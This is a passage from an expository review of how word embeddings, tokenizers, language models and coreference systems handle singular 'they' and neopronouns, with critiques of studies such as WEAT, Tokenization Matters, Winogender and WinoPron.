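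The combined score of 0.916 may not be an effect size, though. Dev and colleagues also report separate scores of 0.2 for the pronouns and 0.718 for the remaining words, which add up to 0.918. Raw sums of s would add up this way, but standardised effect sizes normally don't. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, defines the test as a raw sum and then divides by the standard deviation, so they knew both versions. The match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, 0.916 is a raw sum that depends on the length of the word lists, and it can't be judged large or small.

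WEAT also has known weaknesses. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* cites a proof that it systematically overestimates bias, and *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes that a large effect size does not guarantee statistical significance.

The choice of words is a bigger problem. Because neopronouns have such poor embeddings, Dev and colleagues added other words to stand in for non-binary people. Their main text gives "transman" as an example, though the word list in their appendix omits it. Trans men are men, and most are not non-binary, so the word is a bad proxy. Many trans people also reject the one-word spelling, which may make it more common in hostile writing. The list does include "transgender" and "queer", which also cover many men and women, and "they", "them" and "their", which are mostly plural in Wikipedia.

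WEAT also can't distinguish contempt for a group from reports of that contempt. The ten nearest neighbours of "transgender" include "discrimination", and those of "queer" include "racism". An article about violence against trans people would move "transgender" closer to "terrible" even if its writer was sympathetic. So the score probably reflects an unpleasant context for these words, but it can't show who was hostile, and it relates only loosely to non-binary people. Researchers have since adapted word association to chatbots, and *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports negative associations with "transgender" there too.

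### The gender direction

The best-known method for removing gender bias from embeddings treats gender as a line. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding trained on Google News that represents each word as 300 numbers. The paper's title comes from the finding that subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same vector as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

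They took ten pairs of words, including she and he, mother and father, and Mary and John, and subtracted one word's numbers from the other's in each pair. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the direction along which a set of arrows varies most, showed that a single direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences. They called it the gender direction, g, and measured bias in a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

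DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the average over 327 occupations was 0.08. To remove the bias, they subtracted the part of each neutral word that lay along g and rescaled what was left:

w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

A further step places both words of a pair, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", at equal distances from every neutral word.

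Every difference used to compute g is between a word for men and a word for women, so g captures only that contrast. Suppose each word is represented by three numbers, with "man" at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "woman" at (−0.6, 0.8, 0), so that g is (1, 0, 0). Suppose also that "doctor" is (0, 1, 0) and "nonbinary" is (0, 0, 1). "Doctor" then has a similarity of 0.8 to both "man" and "woman" but zero to "nonbinary". Its cosine with g is also zero, so its DirectBias is zero and the correction doesn't change it.

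The midpoint of the line does not represent non-binary people either. "Nonbinary" falls there in this example, but so would "shoes" or any other word unrelated to gender.

Bolukbasi and colleagues said they were studying female–male bias, and their mathematics allows for more than one direction. Dev and colleagues tried to use that flexibility by running principal component analysis on 12 words such as "he" and "woman", on 12 pronouns such as "they" and "xe", and on all 24 together. They measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) from each smaller group's result to the combined result. The distance was 1.48 for the "he" and "woman" group and 1.93 for the "they" and "xe" group, so they concluded that the combined result mostly captures binary gender.

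That conclusion is doubtful. Distances of 1.48 and 1.93 correspond to cosines of −0.48 and −0.93, but principal component analysis finds a line and assigns its positive end arbitrarily. Unless Dev and colleagues fixed the signs first, the minus signs are meaningless, and the "they" and "xe" direction is the one that lies almost along the combined direction.

They also suspect, more convincingly, that the combined direction reflects word frequency. The 24 words include both "he" and "xem", and the biggest difference among them may well be that some are common and others rare. Adding neopronouns to the word list therefore can't fix the method while neopronoun embeddings are so poor.

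### BERT and two kinds of "they"

GloVe has a single embedding for "they", whether the word refers to a crowd or to one person. BERT computes new numbers for each occurrence from the words around it, so it could in principle keep the two apart. (It has no such chance with "xe", which is missing from its vocabulary as a whole word.)

Dev and colleagues trained BERT to classify a hidden pronoun in a short passage as singular or plural. One classifier learned to distinguish plural "they" from "he", and another to distinguish plural "they" from singular "they" used for a specific person. Both were first trained on "I" and "we". The plural "they" passages came from Wikipedia, and in each one the sentence before the pronoun named at least two people. The singular "they" passages came from the Non-Binary Wiki and were checked by hand.

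Both classifiers then labelled new passages that all contained plural "they". The one trained to tell plural "they" from "he" was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the one trained to tell it from singular "they". Dev and colleagues concluded that BERT separates plural "they" from singular "they" less well than from "he".

English grammar could explain much of this gap, because the verb remains visible when the pronoun is hidden. "Was" after the blank rules out "they", so the classifier trained on "he" could use the verb as a clue. The other classifier lacked this clue because singular and plural "they" both take "were".

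The test also has no singular passages, so a classifier that always answered "plural" would score 100%. The results don't show how often BERT mistakes one person for a group, the error that erases a non-binary person. Differences in style or subject between the two wikis could also have influenced the training.

Later models are much better at this distinction. Hartmann's 2026 comparison tested how well more than 40 combinations of model and prompt classified "they" in 174 Reddit comments as plural, generic or specific singular. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of human annotators. It still did significantly worse on specific singular "they" than on plural "they", though no worse than a selected group of human annotators. The test uses real comments and includes all three categories, so it is better evidence than the BERT experiment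 of what models can do. But it measures only answers, so it doesn't show how a model represents gender internally.

### Inside newer models

Researchers can examine a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact, such as a person's gender, from the model's internal numbers. Much of this work still allows for only two genders. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) acknowledges that gender can be multidimensional but assumes a single dimension for simplicity. *It's How You Ask* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.2 to tell female names from male ones, and *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) relies on pairs such as "husband" and "wife". Such studies can't show how a model represents non-binary people.

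Language models have also learned a binary pattern of gender. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) found that every model it tested associated male sex characteristics with "a man" and female ones with "a woman".

Two studies from 2026 add gender-neutral wording as a third category. One of them, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026), examined five small models that rank documents for search queries. It used documents identical except for male, female or neutral words, copied internal values from a model's run on one version into its run on another, and measured how the ranking score changed. The gendered words already affected the score at the input embeddings, before any further processing, so the embedding table still matters in models that go on to use context.

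*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) searched Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 for neurons (individual units inside a model's layers) that respond to feminine, masculine or neutral sentences. The models then rewrote sentences in one of the three forms while the neurons linked to the other two were switched off. If these neurons control gender, words of the requested kind should become more common. This happened in all eight tests with feminine and masculine targets, but in only one of four with neutral targets. The paper acknowledges that its neutral neurons may not be exclusive to neutral language.

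Neutral wording is also not the same as non-binary gender. "Partner" and "person" leave gender unstated, while "nonbinary" states one.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) did include non-binary people as a group. In its simulated conversations, a user says, for example, "I am a non-binary person" and then talks for six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits that are neutral, stereotypically feminine or stereotypically masculine. The researchers then insert the start of a sentence, "I think the gender of this user is", and take two measurements. One is the gender that a probe predicts from the model's internal numbers, and the other is the gender word that the model rates as the most probable ending. The table shows how often each measure still gave "non-binary".

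| Model | Probe: neutral topics | Probe: feminine | Probe: masculine | Ending: neutral topics | Ending: feminine | Ending: masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 85% | 37% | 27% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 99% | 89% | 77% | 66% | 26% | 31% |
| OLMo 2 | 42% | 31% | 19% | 72% | 44% | 34% |

Six rounds of stereotyped small talk made a stated non-binary identity harder to recover in every model. In Llama, though, the probe failed to recover the stated gender more often for women and men than for non-binary people. The groups differed much more in Gemma's preferred ending, which still matched the stated gender for 82% of women and 51% of men after stereotypes of the other gender, but for almost no non-binary users. It had always matched right after the introduction, so the length or rarity of the word "non-binary" can't fully explain the difference.

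Gemma's written answers also changed with the topic. When users asked for things such as a social media bio with their pronouns, the share of answers that treated them only as non-binary fell from 57% after neutral topics to 27% after masculine ones.

The probe may have succeeded by detecting traces of the word "non-binary", which appeared in every introduction for this group, so its success does not prove that the models understand non-binary gender. It also treated many identities as one category. The three models are small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and date from 2024. Researchers outside the companies cannot examine the internal numbers of the leading closed models.

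Neplenbroek and colleagues largely undid the effect by adding numbers from the probe to the model's own, which pushed the model back towards the stated gender. The user's group then became the most probable ending in more than 77% of conversations for every model. The method only works when the user has stated a gender. For users who had not, pushing the model towards "no information" often made it mention the stereotyped gender more.

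## How tokenizers split neopronouns, and what follows

GloVe had an embedding for every word it counted, including "xe", though that embedding was poor. Today's language models have embeddings only for a fixed list of entries called tokens. A program called a tokenizer cuts incoming text into these tokens. "Her" is on the list and stays whole. Rare words such as "xir" are usually missing, so the tokenizer splits them into fragments, and the model has to infer that the fragments form a pronoun.

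Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, argue that this splitting is one reason models misgender people who use neopronouns. They tested the idea on small models and found a remedy that helped, though its success doesn't prove that splitting was the cause.

### Byte-pair encoding

Many tokenizers, including those of GPT-4 and Llama 2, build their list of tokens with byte-pair encoding, a data compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to words. The algorithm starts with a sample of text and a list of single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the sample, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the list and counts again. It never joins symbols across the gap between two words. The developer decides in advance how many merges to make, and the finished list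 holds the original characters plus one new symbol per merge.

Suppose the sample consists of "her" six times, "sir" four times, "he" three times and "xir" once, and the developer allows four merges.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | "her" becomes | "sir" becomes | "xir" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | h, e, r | s, i, r | x, i, r |
| 1 | h + e (9 times) | he, r | s, i, r | x, i, r |
| 2 | he + r (6 times) | her | s, i, r | x, i, r |
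| 3 | i + r (5 times) | her | s, ir | x, ir |
| 4 | s + ir (4 times) | her | sir | x, ir |

"Her" ends up as one token and "xir" as two. The "i" and "r" in "xir" merge early only because "sir" is common. A fifth merge would have made "xir" a single token, but in real text other pairs are always more frequent and merge first.

A rare pronoun is harder for the model to learn because it appears in few training examples and because the tokenizer, which relies on frequency alone, splits it into pieces.

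Researchers measure splitting with fertility, the average number of tokens per word. In the example, "her" has a fertility of 1 and "xir" has a fertility of 2. Ovalle and colleagues report a fertility of 1.20 for the forms of "he" and "she", compared with 1.87 for neopronouns.

### What the fragments have in common

Models handle many long words split into pieces, but neopronouns are harder because their pieces are short and have many other uses. A tokenizer may cut "xem" into "x" and "em", but "x" also occurs in algebra and in "x-ray", and "em" is also a unit of width in typography. Each token has only one starting embedding, which has to serve all of its uses, whereas the embedding for "him" is shaped almost entirely by its use as an object pronoun.

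Splitting also makes a neopronoun's grammatical role harder to identify. If the tokenizer splits both "xem" and "xyr" after the "x", they begin with the same token, and only the second token distinguishes the object form from the possessive. A model writing "I saw xem" therefore has to produce "x" first, a token that doesn't mark the pronoun as an object.

### Tests on Pythia

Ovalle and colleagues looked for these effects in Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, using versions with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their main measure was pronoun consistency, the share of test items in which the model picks the person's stated pronoun. For "xe", consistency was below 1% at every size.

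Picking at random from 11 sets of pronouns, the number in Hossain and colleagues' test, would give a score of about 9%. The Pythia models scored too low to have been guessing, so they must have systematically preferred other pronouns, even though the input had just given the right one.

Two further measures concern grammar:

- **Case error** is how often the model prefers the wrong form of the right pronoun, as in "xem rarely showed any emotion" where the sentence needs "xe".
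- **Injection error** is how often the model prefers a sentence with an ungrammatical extra word beside the pronoun, as in "the xe rarely showed any emotion".

A model that makes many of these grammatical errors has not learned that the word is a pronoun, let alone whose pronoun it is. Where the errors were more frequent, models also tended to misgender more, using the correct pronoun less consistently (correlations of about −0.45 to −0.63 between errors and consistency).

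These correlations are moderate, and rarity could produce them even if tokenization had no effect. A model that has hardly ever seen "xe" used as a pronoun will be bad at its grammar and also unlikely to choose it.

### Giving each form its own token

As a remedy, Ovalle and colleagues first added every form of "xe" to the token list, so that "xem" and "xyr" each had its own token and embedding, as "him" and "his" do. A new embedding is useless until the model has been trained on examples, so they then trained the models further on biographies, replacing the pronouns in some of them with forms of "xe".

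In the second part, the researchers trained only the embedding layer, the table in which the model looks up its tokens. They reasoned that a model that handles "he" and "she" has already learned how pronouns work and only has to learn that "xe" is another one. Retraining the whole model on a narrow set of biographies could damage what it has already learned.

When 10% of the data had swapped pronouns, ordinary further training brought the smallest model's consistency for "xe" to 14.5%. Adding the new tokens raised this to 37.8%, and also restricting training to the embedding layer raised it to 53.6%. The best result in any of the experiments was 58.4%, so the pronoun was still wrong in about two cases out of five.

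The retrained models improved on "xe" but used "he" and "she" less consistently. Some trade-off is likely in any test where the model chooses from a fixed set of pronouns. If the training merely made "xe" more probable, whatever pronoun the input stated, the score for people who use "xe" would rise and everyone else's would fall. Telling this apart from real learning requires looking at the scores for all the pronouns together. For a product with millions of users, an improvement for "xe" is a poor trade-off if it misgenders more people who use "she".

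### Is splitting the cause?

The comparison between 14.5% and 37.8% is better evidence than the correlations, because the amount of swapped text was the same in both cases and only the tokens differed. But a new token both keeps the word whole and gives it a fresh embedding, without the associations the old fragments had picked up elsewhere, and the gain could come from either change.

Pythia already had "xe" as a single token, and the models still failed on it, which suggests that keeping a neopronoun whole is not enough. If most uses of "xe" in the Pile are not pronouns, as is the case in Wikipedia, the token's embedding had little to do with pronouns.

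Hossain and colleagues tested eight neopronouns on models from 2023 and earlier, and the scores did not follow the pronouns' length or whether tokenizers split them. "Co" was right in only 2.1% of cases and "e" in 5.9%, though both strings are so common that almost any tokenizer will keep them whole. "Thon", which is about 80 times rarer than "co" in the web collection C4, did best, at 18.1%. The models did worst on subject forms such as "xe" (3.2%) and best on reflexive forms such as "xemself" (12.5%), which are the longest and so the most likely to be split.

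These comparisons are rough because each pronoun's score is an average over its five forms, and a tokenizer that keeps "co" whole will probably still split "coself". The ranking also varies between studies. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), which tested a wider range of models, puts "thon" in the harder group with "ae", "co", "e" and "vi", and finds "xe", "ze" and "ey" easier. But "co" and "e" do badly in both studies, which is hard to explain if splitting is the main problem. Their low scores make sense if pronouns are harder for models when they share tokens with other words, whether those tokens are fragments or whole words.

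Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) found a similar contrast in German when they tested, in *GRUFF*, whether seven models reuse a pronoun that the text has introduced. Accuracy averaged 66.7% for the neopronoun "xier", about the same as for "er" (he) and "sie" (she), but 23.5% for "en". "En" is shorter, but it is also one of the most common word endings in German, while "xier" is distinctive.

The scoring may have favoured "xier" a little. Mewes and colleagues compared average probabilities per token, so that pronouns split into more tokens would not be unfairly penalised. But once a model has the first token of "xier", the rest are easy to predict, which raises the average.

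### Separating splitting from rarity

To separate the harm of splitting from the effect of rarity, researchers need to compare equally rare words, some with their own token and some without. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using symbols on either side of the cutoff for a tokenizer's vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding adds symbols in order, and the developer chooses arbitrarily where to stop. If the list stops at 32,000 merges, the symbol from merge 32,000 gets a token and the next candidate does not, though the two are about equally common. Any sudden drop at the cutoff in how well the model predicts strings must therefore come from the tokenizer. Economists use the same method, called regression discontinuity, to compare students who just passed an exam with those who just failed.

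Lesci and colleagues trained their own tokenizers and models because developers seldom publish which strings narrowly missed a tokenizer's vocabulary. In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with an estimated −10.60 for the same strings without their own tokens. Having a token therefore made a string about 17 times as probable in that model, and about 2.7 times as probable in a model with 850 million parameters.

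So splitting a word lowers its probability, separately from the effect of rarity. The drop was smaller in larger models, but it did not fade during training and differed little between models with 340 million and 850 million parameters. It may well persist in much bigger models.

This penalty is too small to explain most of the trouble with neopronouns, though. Even a 17-fold penalty is minor next to the more than thousandfold gap in frequency between "he" and "xe" in the Pile. The experiment also measured how well models predict strings in ordinary text, where the next word isn't given in advance. By contrast, a prompt that includes someone's pronouns as xe/xem/xyr contains all the fragments, so the model can copy them.

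*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better on language tasks when the tokenizer splits none of the words in the input. This is weaker evidence, because split words also tend to be rarer, and rarer words can be harder for other reasons.

### How models put words back together

Models can also repair some of the damage from splitting a word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how models combine a word's fragments into a representation of the whole word. (Pinter also co-wrote *Tokenization Matters*.) By copying internal values between runs, they found that Llama 2 combines the fragments in two stages within a single early layer. The same two stages appeared in all twelve models they examined, spread over one to five layers in models with one common method of tracking word positions and five to ten layers in models with an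 older method.

This repair seems to depend on the model having learned the word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that models retrieve a word's representation from their feed-forward layers, which act as a kind of internal dictionary, before it appears at the word's last token. If training included many examples of a split word, the dictionary can have an entry for it. A small model trained on only a handful of examples of "xem" probably has no such entry. The smallest Pythia model also has only six layers, so if it needs several to assemble a word, few are left to work out whom the word refers to.

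This would explain why splitting could be a serious obstacle in Pythia but a minor one in a large model trained on far more text. Later models' scores also suggest this. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 used each neopronoun tested correctly more than 92% of the time when told which one to use. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, neither model needed special tokens to do so.

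### Do current tokenizers still split neopronouns?

Tokenizers probably do split neopronouns, but there is little direct evidence of it. Tang and colleagues write that tokenizers often split them, but give no counts for the models they tested. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, say that neopronouns rarely get a single token, but cite Ovalle and colleagues for this.

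Token lists have grown since Pythia, whose list has about 50,000 entries. Modal's *What is o200k Harmony?* (2025), a blog post from a cloud computing company, describes the tokenizers that OpenAI released for GPT-4o and alongside GPT-5, which have around 200,000 entries. A longer list has room for rarer words, but much of the extra space goes to other languages and to computer code. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both split "detokenization" into "det", "oken" and "ization", although GPT-4o's list is about twice as long. OpenAI's tokenizers are public, so anyone could count how they split the forms of "xe" or "ze" in a few minutes. A published table covering the main models would settle how each one splits these pronouns.

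Splitting makes neopronouns awkward to study, however well models cope with it. Trinley and colleagues examined how ten models choose between "he", "she" and "they" by swapping internal values between runs and measuring the probability of each pronoun as the next token. They left out "xe" because a pronoun made of two tokens has no single next-token probability. Other researchers who use next-token methods must also decide whether to leave out split neopronouns. Research on how models process pronouns internally may therefore reveal least about people who use neopronouns, the group models have served worst.

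Adding tokens is also a slow way to keep up with neopronouns, since people can always coin more. Ovalle and colleagues trained only the "xe" family, so it is unclear how well the remedy would work with five or ten families that can fill the same positions in a sentence. Each new pronoun would need its own tokens, training examples and another round of training, and only the developer can change a closed model's token list. The remedy does not help people whose neopronouns the developer has never heard of unless the model can also learn the word from the prompt.

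## Coreference: linking "they" and "xe" to the right person

A model that recognises "xe" as a pronoun must still identify whom it refers to, a task called coreference resolution. One respondent to the survey by Dev and colleagues tried this task on a public demonstration of AllenNLP, a language-processing toolkit, using the sentences "Alice Smith plays for the soccer team. They scored the most goals of any ..."

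A coreference system first picks out the words that could refer to someone or something, which in this example are "Alice Smith", "the soccer team" and "they". It then compares "they" with the earlier candidates and either links it to the best match or leaves it unlinked. Most readers would link "they" to Alice, because a team is not a player, but the AllenNLP system linked it to the team.

A summary tool that relied on this link would credit the goals to the team, and a search for Alice Smith's record would miss them. Other respondents expected similar errors in other systems. Hiring software might credit a non-binary applicant's achievements to a group or an employer. A ranking based on how often texts cite a researcher might miss mentions that use "xe". A search of legal records might miss cases of discrimination against non-binary people, which could delay stronger protections.

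Cao and Daumé III (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, describe hypothetical harms such as a grammar checker that objects whenever an author writes "hirself" in a third-person autobiography, and a résumé reader that misses some of a candidate's jobs because the candidate has changed pronouns. Actual harms are hard to trace to coreference resolution because it usually runs inside a larger product.

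### How systems come to assume two genders

Early coreference systems followed hand-written rules. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) describes one from Stanford that first works out each candidate's gender, then applies its rules from most to least precise. Suppose a rule requires a pronoun to match its candidate in gender and number. "Alice Smith" is singular, and a name list would mark "Alice" as female, so a system that treats "they" as plural would reject her as a match but would not rule out "the team" on those grounds.

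Many systems looked up gender in a list that two researchers had compiled from 85 gigabytes of web news. According to this list, 5.2% of mentions of "manager" are female, although women made up 38.5% of managers in the United States. The three systems that Rudinger and colleagues tested treated no managers as women. A list like this records how journalists have written about people, so a program can't use it to determine which pronoun a particular manager uses.

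People make similar guesses from names. In "John and Mary visited her mother", most readers link "her" to Mary because they assume that Mary is a woman and that women use "she". Readers who don't know the names Liang and Aditya can't make the same guess in "Liang and Aditya visited her mother". Cao and Daumé III (2021) use both examples in a longer version of the 2019 paper, also titled *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, where they trace how bias enters at each stage of building a system.

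Later systems learned from annotated text instead of following rules, but that text contained the same assumptions. Cao and Daumé III examined 13 English datasets, seven of which had annotator guidelines that included relevant examples. Of those examples, 37 used "he", nine used "she" and seven used "they". None used a neopronoun, and none used "they" for a specific person. The researchers also searched the datasets' texts for forms of "hir", "xey" and "ey", and found no genuine uses.

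One of the 13, OntoNotes, has been a standard training set since its final version came out in 2013. Baumler and Rudinger (2022), in *Recognition of They/Them as Singular Personal Pronouns in Coreference Resolution*, read 100 of its sentences containing "they" or a related form and found none that used it as one person's pronoun. The true share could still be as high as about 3%, but training on OntoNotes would provide few examples at best. Newspaper style is one likely reason, since the Washington Post added singular "they" to its style guide only in late 2015 and the Associated Press followed in 2017.

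Cao and Daumé III reviewed about 150 language-processing papers that mention gender. Of the 18 coreference papers that dealt with gender as a social category, 17 treated it as binary. They also criticise two of Daumé's earlier papers.

### Hiding the gender cues

To find out how much people and systems rely on gender, Cao and Daumé III took Wikipedia passages with one pronoun and two names, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. They then hid the clues to gender in four ways:

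- They replaced "he" and "she" with "they", "xey" or "ze".
- They replaced each name with an initial and a random surname.
- They replaced gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as "sister" with "sibling".
- They deleted titles such as "Mrs."

With all four changes, a passage about Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt, the younger sister of Lyndon B. Johnson, becomes one about M. Booth, the younger sibling of T. Schneider. The researchers also made versions with only some of the changes to see which clues mattered most.

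Paid online workers answered the questions and rated how sure they were. Such workers often produce the labels that systems learn from, so their habits can end up in the software. Their accuracy fell significantly when the pronoun was neutral, and names were also an important clue. Hiding gendered nouns or titles made no significant difference, but only 3% of the passages had a title, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of titles. Once the pronoun was neutral, hiding the other clues made no further difference, which makes sense because a name like "Rebekah" only helps a reader who has a "she" to match it with.

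Five coreference systems showed much the same pattern, though they were less accurate than the workers throughout. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the pronouns were neutral.

Cao and Daumé III conclude that annotators rely most on gender-based inferences, particularly social stereotypes, to resolve pronouns. The experiment shows that people use gender when they can, but it is weaker evidence that they rely on stereotypes, because linking "she" to Rebekah and not to Lyndon is usually a sound guess. Some of the fall in accuracy with neutral pronouns could also come from confusion, since "they" could refer to both people in a passage and many workers may never have seen "xey".

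### Text by and about trans people

For a more natural test, Cao and Daumé III built GICoref, a collection of 95 documents that includes Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction used with the authors' permission. Forms of "they" make up 35% of the pronouns, forms of "he" 27%, forms of "she" 20% and neopronouns 18%. Some people in the documents change their name or pronouns partway through, and others are misgendered by someone in the text.

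In the table, precision reflects how many of a system's links are correct, and recall how many of the true links it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 | 40.4% | 29.2% | 33.9% |
| Hugging Face | 68.8% | 22.3% | 33.6% |
| Stanford, rule-based | 50.8% | 23.9% | 32.5% |
| Stanford, statistical | 59.8% | 24.1% | 34.3% |
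| Stanford, neural | 59.4% | 24.0% | 34.2% |

The Stanford neural system scores about 60% on the standard OntoNotes test, but its F1 on GICoref is little more than half that. Pronouns can't explain the whole gap, because fan fiction differs from news in many other ways.

In a second measurement that isolates the pronouns better, Cao and Daumé III counted how many pronouns each system found, whether or not it linked them correctly. Every system found at least 95% of the forms of "he" and "she". On average, the systems found about 90% of the forms of "they" but only about 13% of the neopronouns, and two systems found no neopronouns. The systems could therefore still link "they" to the wrong thing after finding it, but they usually failed on neopronouns at the earlier step of finding them.

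### One person or a group?

The best-known test of gender bias in coreference is Winogender, which Rudinger and colleagues built from 120 sentence templates. In one pair, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger. The pronoun refers to the paramedic if the sentence ends with "knew it was too late" and to the passenger if it ends with "were already dead". A model should pick the same person whichever pronoun the sentence uses.

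In half the templates, the pronoun refers to the person with the named occupation, so a perfect system would link each pronoun to that person 50% of the time. The table shows how often three systems did so.

| System | he | she | they |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 72% | 29% | 1% |
| Statistical | 71% | 63% | 50% |
| Neural | 87% | 80% | 36% |

The statistical system's 50% for "they" doesn't show that it chose the right half, even though the figure looks ideal. All three systems often linked "they" to neither person, possibly because the word can also be plural.

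Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in another paper called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, ran a similar test with only "he" and "she". Systems scored 21.1 F1 points higher on average when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the job. Extra training data and corrected word embeddings together removed that gap, but the test doesn't measure whether this helps people who use "they".

Winogender can't reproduce the Alice Smith error, because both candidates are individuals. Baumler and Rudinger therefore rewrote sentences from Winogender and three other tests to make one candidate a named person and the other a group. In their version, several paramedics try to help Riley, and the ending again determines whether "they" means Riley or the paramedics. Baumler and Rudinger made 4,077 templates and filled them with 15 names. Another set used "someone" instead of a name, which made "they"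 generic.

| System | "They" is a named person | "They" is "someone" | "They" is the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-End | 0.8% | 41.6% | 98.4% |
| Clark and Manning | 1.0% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Hugging Face | 1.3% | 2.0% | 98.8% |
| BERT | 14.5% | 61.8% | 84.6% |
| SpanBERT | 6.7% | 49.0% | 92.4% |

All five systems nearly always linked "they" to the group rather than the named person. Three of them linked it to "someone" far more often than to a named person, so they could sometimes treat "they" as singular but rarely did so when the person had a name.

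BERT did best on named people, probably because it had a weaker preference for groups than the other systems, not because it understood the sentences better. It was also the worst at recognising groups, and its average across named people and groups is about 50%, the same as a system would get by always choosing the group. The other four systems average between 48% and 50%. Baumler and Rudinger suggest instead that BERT may have seen this use of "they" in Wikipedia during its initial training.

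### What WinoPron changed

*WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) found several faults in Winogender. Of its 120 templates, 89 used subject pronouns such as "he" and only four used object pronouns such as "him". About 17% needed different wording for "they" because it takes a plural verb. Some pairs of sentences could also be solved without understanding them. In one pair, a counsellor discloses something to a patient in the first sentence, and a patient discloses something to a counsellor in the second. The pronoun refers to the first person mentioned in both, so a system that always chose the first person would get both right.

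The revised test has 120 templates each for subject, object and possessive pronouns. The wording works with every pronoun, and the two sentences in a pair are identical until the pronoun. Gautam and colleagues also added "xe", which brought the total to 1,440 sentences. Models scored ten points lower on average than on Winogender. Object pronouns probably account for part of that drop, because every model scored lower on them and Winogender hardly tested them.

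The table gives F1 scores by pronoun for four of the nine models. LingMess and CAW-coref are specialised coreference systems, SpanBERT is a language model further trained on coreference, and FLAN-T5 is a general model that follows written instructions.

| Model | he | she | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 79.2 | 76.3 | 67.5 | 8.5 |
| CAW-coref | 79.6 | 76.6 | 63.7 | 38.6 |
| SpanBERT-large | 71.5 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
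| FLAN-T5-xl | 88.8 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 88.0 |

LingMess scored 8.5 for "xe" because it almost always failed to link the pronoun to anyone. Its recall was only 4.4%, though its precision was 100%. In a real document, that would separate people who use "xe" from most of what was written about them. For "they", LingMess was about as precise as for "he" but found fewer of the links.

FLAN-T5-xl scored almost equally well on all four pronouns, but it had an easier task. Its prompts identified the pronoun and often listed the two possible answers, so it didn't have to find the pronoun itself, the step where older systems failed on neopronouns. It still did worse on "xe" in simpler sentences that mentioned only one person, scoring 69.4 compared with 88.2 for "he", although Gautam and colleagues note that some of the prompts for these sentences confused the model.

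Average scores also hide inconsistency. FLAN-T5-xl answered correctly with all four pronouns in only 55.3% of the templates. In the rest, it was either right with some pronouns and wrong with others, or wrong with all four.

### Newer models and real comments

The models in these tests are now old. In Hartmann's 2026 comparison on Reddit comments, only one of the 73 human annotators classified "they" more accurately than Kimi K3, scoring 95.7% to the model's 94.5%.

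Hartmann recruited only women aged 20 to 27, reasoning that young women tend to lead changes in language and are more likely to use singular "they". The model was therefore compared with people chosen because they were likely to do well, although many of the paid online annotators were inattentive.

Kimi K3 made no errors on plural "they" and scored lower on specific singular "they", but the gap may not reflect a real weakness. The statistical test (p = 0.038) compared whole runs of the model, not individual comments, so a few unusually hard comments could have produced the difference. If the gap is real, overall accuracy would tend to hide it. Hartmann estimates that the model would score 98.6% on an ordinary mix of comments, because most uses of "they" are plural. A developer who saw only that figure could miss errors concentrated among people who use "they".

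The study doesn't separate non-binary people from people whose gender is unknown, so it can't show how often models mistake a non-binary person for a group. Hartmann also left out comments that were ambiguous even in context, and did not test neopronouns.

A model that recognises "they" as singular could still link it to the wrong person. In a 2025 competition that Hartmann describes, specialised systems still did better than large language models at the full task of coreference. They can also be much faster. One processed in 16 minutes what took a system built on a language model about a day and a half. Companies with millions of documents therefore have a reason to keep using specialised systems, some of which handle "xe" as badly as LingMess.

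### Names that programs miss

Some systems fail before they reach the pronoun because they don't recognise the name as a person's. Respondents to the survey by Dev and colleagues found that AllenNLP's named entity recognition tool could not correctly label a full name when the first name was a single letter, as in "A Boyd". They expected similar trouble with chosen names that are also ordinary nouns. If a coreference system relied on these labels to find people, it could not link later pronouns to a person whose name had been missed.

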